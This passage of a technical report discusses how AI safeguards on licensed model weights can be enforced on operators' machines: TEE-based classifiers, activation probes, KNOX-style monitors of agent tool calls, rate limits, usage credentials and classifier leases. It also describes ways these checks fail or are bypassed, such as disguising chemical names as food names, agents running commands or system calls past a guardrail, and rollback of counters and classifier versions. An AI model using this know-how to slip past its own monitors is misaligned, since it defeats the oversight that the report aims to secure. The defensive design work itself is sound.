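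Confidential services can run filters in TEEs, but some choose not to. Tinfoil states that nobody classifies, moderates or inspects the traffic of its API, the interface that other companies' programs use. A valid attestation for the API therefore proves that the machine is running software without a filter. In Tinfoil Chat, the company's chat application, safeguard models do review answers inside TEEs. If they find a violation, Tinfoil receives a one-bit flag and a conversation ID, but not the text or the category of violation. Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy* adds that repeated violations can lead to suspension. A model owner would need the safeguards to block answers about dangerous weapons, but Tinfoil describes them only as a source of flags.

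Even a one-bit violation flag may reveal too much for some data owners. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which concerns messaging services, proposes that no third party should see or use encrypted content or anything non-trivial derived from it. A violation flag is derived from the content, so a classifier that blocks an answer and reports to nobody outside the TEE fits that rule better, although the AI company then learns nothing about attempted misuse.

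OpenAI is also working on the problem. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that confidential computing and attestation can support strong guardrails without routine human access to conversations. Tetali listed appeals among the open difficulties. If the classifier wrongly blocked a hospital's question that nobody outside the TEE could read, the hospital would have to disclose the question to contest the decision.

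### Checking an answer as the model writes it

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services display the tokens as they arrive. If the classifier checks only the complete answer, the user has to wait until the model finishes before seeing any of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that avoids most of this delay. Its exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, reading each batch together with the conversation so far. This context helps because a user can ask the model to replace chemical names with food names, and the answer alone would look like a recipe.

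To block an answer rather than just report it, the serving software has to hold each batch of tokens until the classifier clears it. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and each batch has 50, the user sees text about half a second late, plus the time the classifier takes. Smaller batches shorten the delay but need more checks. LiteLLM's logging mode forwards each piece without waiting for the scan, so the user may have the whole answer before the log records a violation.

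Holding batches back can still let a small part of a dangerous answer through, because the opening may look harmless and the software cannot recall batches it has sent. If the classifier crashes halfway through an answer, the software should stop at the last batch that the classifier cleared.

Some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to choosing each token, instead of its text. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which computes *p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*), where *ψ* is a list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *ψ*, so the probe adds almost no computation.

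A probe needs access to the model's internal state, which an outside gateway does not have. Llama-3-8B, the model in the HE-Guardrail experiments, produces 4,096 activations per token in each layer. At two bytes each, that is about 8 kilobytes per layer for a token whose text takes up a few bytes. The owner could send the activations to another attested TEE, but moving them would take more work than running the probe. Sending them to an ordinary machine would be worse, because activations can reveal the prompt and details of the model. The probe therefore belongs in the same process as the model, even if a larger text classifier runs in a neighbouring container.

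Checks that use little memory can also fail to reduce attacks. Min and colleagues tested JBShield, a guardrail that reads activations and needed only about 5 GiB of extra memory under encryption. Attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time both with and without JBShield, while Llama Guard reduced the rate to 7.1%.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: a working prototype

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* tested its wrapper program, which places a guardrail in the path of an agent's messages and tool calls. The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a trusted execution environment. Users who chatted with the agent on Telegram could ask for an attestation and use it to check that the guardrail had processed the answer.

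The experiment simulated three kinds of tampering. It changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials, and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's check caught every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but none of the trials tested whether a request could reach the agent without going through the wrapper.

The researchers timed two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki, a fact-checker that searches the web.

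| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's answer to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's answer to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE must keep the whole guardrail program in memory. That is about $140 a month, little compared with the cost of the GPUs that run a large model. The slowdown came from encryption and from the proxies that connect the TEE to the network. A classifier on the same GPU server as the model would not need those proxies, so its percentage slowdown may differ.

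Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages in the test (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). If callers sent 1,000 similar unsafe messages, about 460 would pass, and each could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

The prototype's wrapper called Llama Guard through the API of OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hosted models, instead of running it in the TEE. The attestation therefore covers the code that made the call, but not the classifier's code or weights. If OpenRouter had substituted a weaker classifier, the measurement would have stayed the same. The paper leaves it to the user to decide whether to trust such services. The national cloud would have to run the classifier locally and measure its weights, because calling an outside service would send every patient's prompt off the machine.

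The paper also warns that a malicious agent might run commands inside the TEE to bypass the guardrail, and suggests accepting only agents that consist of text instructions. Licensed weights are safer in this respect because a file of numbers cannot run commands by itself. The owner must still choose a file format that cannot contain programs and keep any tools the model can use away from the classifier.

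### KNOX: proof that each check came before the action

An agent can do harm by sending an email or running a command before anyone reads its final answer. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before it happens. It is intended for regulators who want to test AI systems without seeing the weights, but an owner could use the same method for a required safeguard.

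A planning model first reads the user's prompt and lists the tool calls the task should need. A program called the reference monitor then compares every call with the list and runs up to four checks, or guards, which cover the order and content of the calls, access to the operating system, compliance with privacy law, and stop conditions such as a timeout. The tool runs only if every applicable guard passes. The privacy guard uses another language model to judge compliance. It might allow a hospital's agent to send test results to an insurer for payment but forbid sending them to a marketing company.

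The monitor records each call and verdict in a chain of hashes, *c*ᵢ = Hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is the record's position and *m*ᵢ is a hash of its contents. Each hash takes the previous one as input, so deleting or reordering a record changes the final value. The TEE signs that value, so anyone with the records can confirm that the monitor evaluated every applicable guard before the tool ran. If the monitor cannot produce an attestation, it does not run the tool.

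In tests on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, the hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds and each further signature about 0.1 milliseconds. With all four guards on, the overhead was 0.02–0.08% of the running time for a single agent and at most 0.42% for several agents in parallel. These figures include the evidence and the simple comparisons, but not the judge's computation or the general slowdown from using a TEE. An owner who adds a large classifier should expect it to add much more overhead than the proof does.

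The guards that compare hashes made no mistakes in the tests, but the judge made some. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the three agent models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of permitted disclosures.

KNOX also shows how hard it is to make every request pass through a monitor. Once the monitor has approved a tool, the tool's own code can make requests to the operating system (system calls) that the monitor cannot detect. The monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls in a set of 100 cases. Adding filters in the operating system raised this to 100%, but the hardware's attestation does not directly prove that the machine installed those filters. Duddu and colleagues propose including the filters in the attestation's measurements, which would provide that proof.

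The national cloud would have to decide who may read the records, because they include the tool calls, which could contain the full text of an email to a patient. The ministries could keep the records and show them to an auditor, while the AI company received only the signed result. For plain chatbots, Duddu and colleagues suggest replacing the list of tool calls with a judge that reads prompts and answers, but they did not test this version.

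### Open and secret classifiers

Proof-of-Guardrail requires an open guardrail, so that users can inspect the program and compute its hash themselves. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets a similar requirement for all the software in a TEE, because outsiders cannot otherwise rely on it to keep their data private.

An attacker can test 10,000 failed versions of a question about nerve agents against an open classifier on their own computer without leaving any trace on the national cloud's machines. If the classifier is secret, every attempt must go through the deployed system, where the software can count refusals. The operator can still make many attempts on its own machines, so secrecy slows down a determined operator but doesn't stop it.

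The owner can get much of both benefits with an open program that loads secret classifier weights and checks their hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposes the same split for language models. The weights inside such a program could misclassify a prompt, but they could not open a network connection and leak it.

The ministries would still not know what the classifier blocks. *Attestable Audits* suggests a way to find out. It runs a benchmark inside a TEE, so that the model's provider and the auditor can keep their material secret from each other. An auditor for the ministries could submit 5,000 ordinary government prompts, including political ones, and the TEE would publish the share the classifier blocked, along with the classifier's hash. However, the paper tested a language model, Llama-3.1, rather than a classifier. A good result would also apply only to prompts like those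 in the sample.

Keeping the classifier secret is probably worth this trouble for biological weapons, where one successful rehearsal could lead to great harm. Rehearsal matters less for a filter on insults or spam, and an open classifier would spare the ministries an audit.

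## Can rate limits and restrictions on users, places and purposes be enforced on the operator's own machines?

Some of them can. A model owner can limit total use fairly well by rationing the keys and permissions that the machines need. Restrictions on users are only as reliable as whoever issues the accounts. Restrictions on place depend on someone knowing where each chip is, and restrictions on purpose depend mostly on what the user declares.

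A classifier can judge a prompt from the conversation alone, but a rate limit depends on how many requests came earlier. Restrictions on users, places and purposes depend on facts outside the machine. None of this information is in the measured files, and the Agentic AI Foundation points out that before the first request, the key service has already decided whether to release the key.

### Counting to 10,000

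Suppose the AI company allows the national cloud 10,000 requests a day. The simplest way to enforce this limit is to count requests inside the TEE. Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues did this with image-recognition models in *MLCapsule* (2018). Their software adds one to a stored counter for each query and returns an error once the counter passes a stored threshold. They wanted to preserve pay-per-query pricing, such as the $1.50 Google then charged for 1,000 image queries.

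A TEE's memory is empty after a restart, so if the request count is kept only there, the operator can restart the machine and get another 10,000 requests. Saving the count to disk doesn't solve the problem, because the operator controls the disk. The software can encrypt the saved file so that nobody can read or edit it, but a technician can still copy the file in the morning, when the count is zero, and put the copy back at lunchtime. The software accepts the old copy because it is a genuine file.

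This is a rollback attack. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users back up secret keys protected by a short PIN and limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could use up the guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and start guessing again.

An operator can also get around a daily limit by running more copies of the model. If twenty machines each allow 10,000 requests a day, the national cloud gets 200,000 without tampering with anything. The owner can't treat every copy as an attack, because the cloud may have good reasons to run twenty machines.

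Some copies are also hard to detect. Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects single programs, does not limit how many copies of a program run on one computer, and every copy can read a secret that another has saved. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14 vulnerable to copying. Three of the 14 already had counters that protected them against rollback.

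Key release helps because each launch requires the data key, so the owner can count the copies it has allowed to run. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a machine with one attested deployment could start a second one that skips all monitoring. Without the data key, that second deployment could not run the licensed model. This protection fails if the approved software saves the data key to disk for later restarts, so an owner who wants to count copies should forbid that.

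### Making the limit hold

A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that can only go up. The software raises it each time it saves the request count, and writes the new value into the saved file. After a restart, the software rejects an old file because its value is lower than the counter's. But Briongos and colleagues note that SGX machines in the cloud have no such counters, and a counter does not stop copying.

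Nimble does the same job with a ledger, a list that programs can add to but nobody can delete from. Small programs in several TEEs store the latest entry. When the serving software restarts, it sends them a nonce, and a majority must sign the nonce together with the latest entry. Suppose entry 57 records 9,000 requests, and the operator supplies a saved file from entry 20, which records 3,000. The signatures show that the latest entry is 57, so the software rejects the file.

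The ledger can also keep one count for all twenty machines. A machine must give the expected position of each entry it writes. If two machines both try to write entry 58, only one succeeds, and the other has to read the new count before trying again. The version of Nimble that stores its data across several sites handles about 3,000 writes a second, and 10,000 requests a day is only about one every nine seconds. The national cloud could run the ledger itself. It could switch the ledger off, which would stop the model, but it could not reset the count as long as the TEEs remain secure.

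This strictness also blocks legitimate repairs, such as restoring a backup after a disk failure. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* proposes a system that allows rollbacks if a policy authorises them. For a request limit, that authorisation would have to come from the AI company. Otherwise, the national cloud could restore an earlier count and claim it was making a repair.

The owner can avoid shared storage by dividing the allowance among the keys it releases. If it admits twenty launches a day and allows each 500 requests, the total cannot exceed 10,000. Each restart counts as one of the twenty launches.

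When a machine stops responding, the owner can't tell whether it has crashed or the operator has only disconnected it. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* that admitting a replacement may leave two copies running, while waiting for the old copy to answer may mean waiting forever. They use short leases, so a copy that can't renew its permission shuts down.

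### Quota tickets

An owner can also issue the allowance as signed tickets. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the closest precedent, a design that would let a regulator stop AI chips from working by no longer licensing them. Each licence names one chip, has its own number and allows a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names that chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then counts down the allowed cycles and stops working at zero.

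A ticket for licensed weights could count requests instead. The key in this example is invented.

```
Ticket 318

  for        the launch with public key 4f2a
  allows     500 requests
  valid on   7 October
  signed by  the model owner
```

Petrie's chip needs permanent memory to record which licences it has used. One option is eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. The ticket above avoids this problem because it names the public key that the TEE generated at launch. After a restart the machine has a new key, so the old ticket no longer works. The operator loses whatever was left on it, as in Petrie's simplest design.

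Tickets don't need a permanent connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chip licences could arrive on physical media. A government with an isolated data centre could likewise receive a month's tickets on a memory stick. The paper also identifies forged licences as a key risk. Petrie would guard against a stolen signing key by requiring signatures from several regulators, and an AI company could similarly require two of its staff to sign.

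The operator could also save tickets to use after the owner stops issuing them. The date on each ticket prevents this only if the machine has the correct date. The host normally influences a virtual machine's clock, and an operator who could move it forward a day would also reset any daily count. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023) describes a hardware feature that stops the host from turning the clock back or speeding it up.

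Hanzlik and colleagues propose an even tighter control, in which the owner must sign a hash of each query, without seeing the query itself, before the software will answer. This lets the owner count queries exactly and stop the service immediately, but every request depends on a connection to the owner. The owner would also learn when the ministries are busy, and could guess a short, predictable prompt by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results, unless the software added random characters to the query before hashing it.

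| Method | After a restart | Daily total for twenty copies | What the owner supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in memory | Starts again at zero | 200,000, and more with restarts | Nothing |
| Hardware counter in each machine | Continues | 200,000 | Nothing |
| Shared ledger | Continues | 10,000 | Approval of the ledger's software |
| Twenty launches of 500 requests | Uses up another launch | 10,000 | A key for each launch |
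| Signed tickets | The unused balance is lost | 10,000 | Tickets for each day |

Customers may resist all of these limits. NVIDIA presents on-premises models as a way to reduce dependence on metered use. An owner worried mainly about someone collecting answers to train an imitation of the model could set the rate limit well above normal use, so that most customers would never notice it.

### Who may use the model

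The AI company can restrict access to staff of the named ministries and hospitals by putting the public keys of approved issuers into the measured configuration. An issuer signs a credential for each member of staff, and the person's device uses a private key to prove that the credential belongs to it. The software in the TEE checks the credential and the proof before passing the prompt on. Gloria Z notes that such checks do not require the service provider or an auditor to link people's identities to their data.

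An attestation can prove that the software makes these checks, but not that the issuer of the credentials is honest. The national cloud, for example, might be chosen as issuer because it already manages the ministries' accounts. It could then sell access to a private intelligence firm by registering the firm as a clerk in the health ministry and signing a credential for it. The signature would be valid, so the software would answer the firm's questions.

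If the AI company issued the credentials, the national cloud could not add users, but the company would need a list of the country's civil servants and would have to track every resignation. The ministries and hospitals are probably better issuers, since they know their staff and do not sell computing. The AI company could approve each ministry's issuing key and cap the number of users. For example, it could number the health ministry's credentials from 1 to 3,000 and keep one request count per number, so that the ministry would gain nothing by signing two credentials with the same number.

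Even an honest issuer can't stop an approved user from submitting someone else's questions. A smart card makes a credential hard to copy, but its owner can still relay questions for paying strangers. A limit of 40 requests a day per person would at least keep that business small.

Some methods can limit each person's use without keeping a record of what that person does. In *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026), the user encrypts a credential, the current time period and a counter. The trusted execution environment (TEE) checks them and turns them into a one-time token that nobody can link to the user. The host rejects any token it has already received. One processor core handles about 13,900 requests a second.

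STAR is designed for a service that wants to limit its users, so the host keeps the list of used tokens and verifies people's identities when they register. An operator who wanted more requests could delete the list or register fictitious people. The paper's security definition allows *K* × *N* requests in each period, where *K* is the limit per account and *N* is the number of accounts, and assumes that identity checks prevent duplicates. With a limit of 40 requests a day per account, the national cloud could gain 10,000 requests a day by registering 250 fictitious clerks. For licensed weights, the list would have to be kept in the ledger, and someone other than the operator would have to register users.

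Anonymity can also make resale easier. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a draft internet specification, describes allowances that users can spend without the issuer linking their purchases. A user can spend zero credits to get a new token with the same balance, then give it to someone else, and the issuer cannot link it to the old one. The draft presents this as a useful feature, but an owner trying to restrict access would have to disable it.

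### Where the machine is

The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the attestation can be traced to that key. The AI company can therefore list the approved chips in its release policy. The attestation identifies the chip but not its location, so the operator could move the racks to another country and the chips would produce the same attestations there.

Someone has to link the chips' identities to a location. An inspector could record them when the national cloud installs the machines, then return unannounced to check that they are still there. Petrie's licensing scheme may only require the applicant to state where the chips are. Fernandez and colleagues warn that tying software to particular physical machines makes it harder to expand, migrate and keep running. With a list of approved chips, the national cloud would need the owner's approval before it could use a replacement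 for a broken chip.

Network addresses are weak evidence of a machine's location, because the operator controls the network and can route traffic through another country. Reply times are better evidence, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in the capital sends a nonce and gets a reply signed in the TEE within four milliseconds, the machine is at most 400 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A circle with a 400-kilometre radius may cross a border, so the method works best for large countries or with several servers.

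Customers often want the same restriction on location as the model's owner. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are becoming available in customers' own data centres, for organisations with strict rules on where their data may go. Such an operator has little reason to move its machines abroad. It could still let people abroad connect to them, so the owner needs restrictions on users as well as on location.

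### What the answer is for

A licence may forbid screening political opponents, but the software receives only a citizen's letter and a request to summarise it, which could serve that purpose or an ordinary one. The software can make the user choose a purpose from an approved list and can keep a signed record of the choice, but it cannot detect a lie. In Petrie's licence application, too, the applicant states the purpose.

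A declaration is still worth having, because an auditor can compare it with what the ministry did. The owner can also restrict purposes by licensing a narrower program. A hospital, for example, could get a software image that accepts only patient records in the hospital's own format, adds a fixed instruction and returns a one-page summary. This program would be little use for screening opponents, although text hidden in a record might still redirect the model. The hospital would also lose most of what makes a general model useful.

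### Park and Sandhu's usage-control model

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) provides a general framework for such rules. Traditional access control decides whether someone may open a file but doesn't check what they do afterwards. The model adds checks that continue during use and permissions that can change as a result of use. It bases decisions on authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations are rules about the attributes of the user and of the thing they want to use. Obligations are things the user must do, such as accepting terms. Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time or the device.

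| | Before the model starts | While it works |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user works for a named hospital, and today's count is below 10,000 | The hospital has not withdrawn the user's credential |
| Obligation | The user has declared a purpose | The user's agent keeps sending records to the hospital's log |
| Condition | The chip is on the approved list | The system is not under a security alert |

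The right-hand column matters most for agents. If an agent works on hospital files for six hours and the hospital dismisses the person using it after the first hour, a check made only at the start would let the agent keep running for five more hours.

Park and Sandhu also distinguish between changing an attribute before, during and after use. This timing matters for the request count, *n*. If the software answers first and then records *n* + 1, the operator can cut the power in between and get an answer that is never counted. Two requests that arrive together at *n* = 9,999 could also both pass a limit of 10,000. The software should therefore check that *n* < 10,000 and save *n* + 1 as one indivisible step, and only then answer. A crash may then use up a request without returning an answer, but it never gives the operator an extra request. *Specifying a Usage Control System* lists this kind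 of concurrency, continuous checks and obligations among the difficulties of specifying such systems precisely.

The model depends on every attribute coming from a trusted source, but doesn't specify how to find one. On the national cloud, the hardware authenticates the chip, the ledger records the usage count, and the hospital confirms who its staff are, but the only evidence of purpose is the user's own statement.

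### Lessons from digital rights management

Film and music companies faced a similar problem when they began selling digital copies, because they wanted to limit what customers did with players the customers owned. Their solutions are called digital rights management (DRM). Film companies combined encryption with contracts. A manufacturer of DVD players received decryption keys only if it signed a licence containing robustness rules, which set out how well the player had to protect the keys and the decrypted film.

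One careless manufacturer was enough to break DVD copy protection. In 1999, programmers extracted a key from a software player whose manufacturer had not hidden it properly, and a program called DeCSS soon let anyone decrypt DVDs. Blu-ray's designers later made it possible to revoke a player's keys, so that new discs will not play on a compromised player.

An AI company could use the same approach and give the key only to operators who accept rules about locked cages, disabled debugging ports and the ledger that stores the request count. It would also face the same danger from a weak licensee. If the company licenses its model to twelve national clouds and one leaks the weights, the safeguards on the other eleven no longer protect much.

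In other ways, the model owner is better off than a film company. It deals with a few known operators whom it can inspect and sue, rather than millions of anonymous customers. Anyone can point a camera at a screen and record a film, but a model's weights never need to leave the TEE, and each answer reveals only a little about them.

DRM offers less guidance on limiting use. DVD region codes were meant to limit where films could be watched, but the player checked its own setting rather than its location, so a viewer could get around the limit by buying a player from another region. Park and Sandhu noted in 2004 that commercial DRM focused on payment and hardly dealt with transactions between businesses. Film companies had no need to control purpose, because a film is the same for every viewer, whereas a model gives each user new answers, which may help them do harm.

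## How are classifiers kept up to date on machines the model owner cannot reach?

The model owner cannot force an update onto a machine it cannot reach, but it can make the old version stop working. It signs each new classifier and gives the machine a lease, which is permission to run the model until a set time. The software in the TEE stops answering requests when the lease runs out, and the owner renews the lease only for machines with a recent enough classifier. Short leases remove old classifiers quickly, but they cause outages if the operator's review of an update takes longer than the lease.

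### Why every update needs fresh approval

Suppose someone publishes a way to disguise questions about nerve agents as recipes, and the disguised questions get past the national cloud's classifier. The AI company could install a retrained classifier on its own service as soon as it was ready, but on the national cloud, the key service and the ministries would both reject the new classifier's hash until someone approved it.

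Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a well-designed program for the TEE might rarely need to change, because the same loader can run many models, but a classifier has to change whenever attackers find a new way to evade it. A patch to the guest system's kernel also needs approval, because it alters the attestation even if the classifier stays the same. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* leaves the guest system and its runtime policy to the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software.

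NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator replace a broken virtual machine to restore service. But even in an emergency, if the repair changes a measured component, the key service releases no production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

### From version 42 to version 43

The national cloud runs version 42 of the classifier on twenty machines. An update might go like this:

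1. The AI company trains version 43 to recognise the recipe disguise, and packs its weights, thresholds and category list into one bundle.
2. It tests the bundle on the new attack, on older attacks and on ordinary hospital questions. It also checks on a test machine that the key service accepts the bundle and refuses an altered copy.
3. Two employees sign the bundle with keys that they keep offline.
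4. The company adds the hash of version 43 to the release policy and leaves version 42 there for now.
5. The national cloud and the ministries review the update. They rebuild any changed program code and compare hashes, and they run their own prompts through the new classifier to look for unexpected refusals.
6. The national cloud starts one machine with version 43, moves some users to it, and then replaces the other nineteen in small groups.
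7. The company removes version 42 from the release policy.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for much the same steps when someone updates the inference server: capturing the new measurements, approving the policy change and keeping the old values in case the service has to be rolled back. It does not mention classifiers.

### A new image or a signed file

If the classifier is part of the serving image, every classifier update requires a new image. Everyone who approved the old image has to check the new one, and each machine has to restart, obtain the key and load terabytes of weights again.

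The owner can instead put a small loader in the image, along with the owner's public key and a rule for accepting classifier bundles. The loader accepts a bundle only if the owner has signed it and its version number is at least a stated minimum. The loader can then replace the classifier while the model keeps running, without changing the image's hash.

| | Classifier inside the image | Separate signed bundle |
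|---|---|---|
| What the other parties review | The whole new image | The new classifier's behaviour |
| Interruption | Restart and reload the weights | A short pause, or none |
| What the attestation shows | The exact classifier, through the image's hash | The exact classifier, if the loader reports the bundle's hash |
| Main danger | Slow updates | A stolen signing key, or an owner who signs something the operator would not accept |

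The loader must add the bundle's hash and version to every later attestation. Otherwise, the attestation would look the same for every classifier the owner had ever signed. The loader should also accept only data, not program code, so a ministry that has approved the loader only has to review what each new bundle blocks.

The minimum version also has to be stored where the operator cannot change it. If it is in the image, the owner needs a new image to raise it. If it is in a file on disk, the operator can restore an older file. The lease is a better place, because the machine regularly needs a new lease anyway.

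```
Lease 91

  for                  the launch with public key 4f2a
  answers              nonce 77c0
  lasts                7 days from when the machine sent the nonce
  minimum classifier   version 43
  signed by            the model owner
```

A signed bundle is probably the better choice for classifier weights, thresholds and category lists, which change often. Routing rules and program code should stay in the image, because a mistake there could let prompts bypass the classifier.

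### Why the machine needs a lease and a clock

Removing version 42 from the release policy prevents only new launches, because a running machine already has the key. A machine that ran for 200 days without a restart could use version 42 the whole time. NVIDIA's emergency procedure has the same limit because it works by stopping key release. It also requires a record of who stopped the release, why, and how recovery will be approved.

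The measured software therefore has to enforce the lease itself. It checks the remaining time before each answer, and when the lease expires, it stops accepting prompts and erases the key and the weights from memory. The operator cannot remove this check without changing the measurement, but may be able to interfere with the clock.

*RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that many TEEs have access only to an untrusted clock outside the TEE. An operator who controlled that clock could keep setting it back so that the lease never ended. The architecture describes three ways to judge whether an attestation is recent: signed timestamps, nonces, and epoch IDs, which are markers that a central service periodically sends to all participants.

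With epoch IDs, a machine needs no clock, but an attacker who blocks these markers can hold it in a past epoch. A verifier that receives newer markers will reject the machine's attestations as stale. The machine cannot detect that a marker is late, though, so a lease that depended on markers alone would continue. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) defines a format for such markers, including a counter that only rises. Its security section contained only the word "TODO", and the IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) was still a draft in July.

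Birkholz also suggests combining methods. If a machine's clock is trustworthy but not set to the right time, one exchange with a nonce can link it to someone else's clock. AMD's Secure TSC, which stops the host from turning the clock back, could serve as the trustworthy clock. The software records the TSC value and sends a nonce. The owner signs a lease containing the nonce, and the software counts seven days from when it sent the nonce. If the operator delays the reply, less of the lease is left to use. After a restart, the software sends a new nonce, so an old lease no longer works.

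The counter must also keep running while the host pauses the virtual machine. Otherwise, the operator could pause a machine running version 42 and resume it months later. On hardware without a reliable counter, the owner can instead end the lease after a set number of requests, as with quota tickets.

### How long an old classifier can survive

Let *L* be the length of the lease and *R* the time the operator needs for its review, both in days. The AI company publishes version 43 on day 0 and from then on renews leases only for machines that run it. A machine that renewed just before publication can use version 42 until day *L*. If the review takes longer than the lease, the machine then stops for *R* − *L* days.

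With a 30-day lease, the old classifier can run for up to 30 days after its replacement is published. If the lease lasts 7 days and reviewing the replacement takes 14, service stops for 7 days if the machine renewed its lease just before publication, and for 10 days if only 4 days were left on the lease. An operator with a 7-day lease should therefore renew it every day if it can.

The company can prevent the outage by renewing leases for the old version until a deadline, with no renewed lease running past it. The old classifier then stays in use until the deadline or the end of the machine's existing lease, whichever is later. The table assumes that each machine renewed its lease just before day 0.

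| Lease | Operator's review | Owner renews the old version until | Longest use of the old classifier | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | Day 0 | 30 days | None |
| 7 days | 14 days | Day 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | Day 14 | 14 days | None |
| 1 day | 14 days | Day 14 | 14 days | None |
| 1 day | 2 days | Day 2 | 2 days | None |

Cutting the lease from seven days to one doesn't help as long as the review takes fourteen. A faster review helps more, and this is the main reason to use bundles that contain only data. The operator could also agree in advance to install urgent bundles immediately and review them afterwards. Even then, attackers have time before day 0, while the company notices the recipe disguise and retrains the classifier. If that takes five days, a 30-day lease leaves up to 35 days in which the trick works.

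Hardware makers allow much longer to install updates. When Intel fixes a flaw in its TEEs, it publishes new verification data that lets a verifier recognise unpatched processors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that the data published on 10 February 2026 becomes the default only on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier has to request it. In 2023, Intel described a gap of only six to eight weeks between publication and the change of default. A year gives data centres time to patch and restart their servers, but an owner who leaves the default in place could release its weights to processors with publicly known flaws. The owner should request the new data before it becomes the default.

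The model owner can still allow some delay in patching. Intel's guidance for its attestation service describes a policy that checks the processor's status, whether its patch date falls within a grace period, and which security advisories apply. The owner might allow 60 days for a minor flaw and no delay for a flaw that exposes memory.

This works only if the verifier has current data. Intel says that verification data commonly expires after 30 days, and that a platform owner can create a grace period by not loading new data into its cache. If the national cloud ran the cache, it could delay a new requirement by about a month. In November 2025, Intel asked verifiers to refresh their lists of revoked certificates so that they would reject attestations from a bot linked to an attack called TEE.fail. A sample verification tool that came with the bot had an old list and still accepted them.

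### Returning to an older version

The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, addresses two attacks that could keep a classifier out of date. A rollback attack here restores an older software version rather than an older request count. In a freeze attack, someone keeps supplying the same old files so that the machine never detects a new version.

The framework gives each signed list of files a version number and an expiry date. The updating program rejects a list with a lower number than the last one it accepted, and reports a possible freeze if the list has expired. An automated process often signs a separate short statement confirming which list is the latest, so the keys that approve the files can stay offline. Another list records which versions belong together.

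The AI company would have to add protection against the operator and a response to a suspected freeze. The framework defends a machine against an attacker on the network or in the download service, but here the attacker may be the operator, who also controls the disk. The operator could restore the disk from a day when version 42 was the latest, erasing the updating program's record of version 43. The minimum version in a fresh lease prevents this, as would the shared ledger used for counting requests. The framework leaves the response to a suspected freeze to the application, so without a lease requirement the machine could keep running the old classifier.

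If the model owner keeps old classifier versions approved, the operator can roll back to them. While version 42 is in the active policy, the operator can choose it at any launch, even after version 43 is released. NVIDIA's advice to preserve old values is still sensible, since version 43 might refuse half the hospitals' questions. The owner could keep the old hash on file and restore it to the policy only when it agrees that version 43 is faulty. It could also sign the contents of version 42 again as version 44, so that the version number still rises when machines return to the older classifier.

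A classifier could have a security version number like the one used for microcode, a processor's internal software. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, explains that the processor refuses microcode with a lower number than it already has, and that Intel may raise the number when an update fixes a security problem. The AI company would raise the classifier's number for an update that addresses the recipe disguise, but not for one that only reduces false alarms about pathogens, so the operator could freely undo the false-alarm update.

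### Connected, occasionally connected and air-gapped sites

| | Always connected | Connected every 14 days | Air-gapped, courier takes 3 days each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| How updates arrive | Download | Download at the next connection | Signed files on a memory stick |
| When the owner sees proof of installation | At the next renewal, within hours | At the next connection | When the courier returns, days later |
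| Example lease | 24 hours, renewed every 6 | 21 days | 30 days, of which 6 pass in transit |
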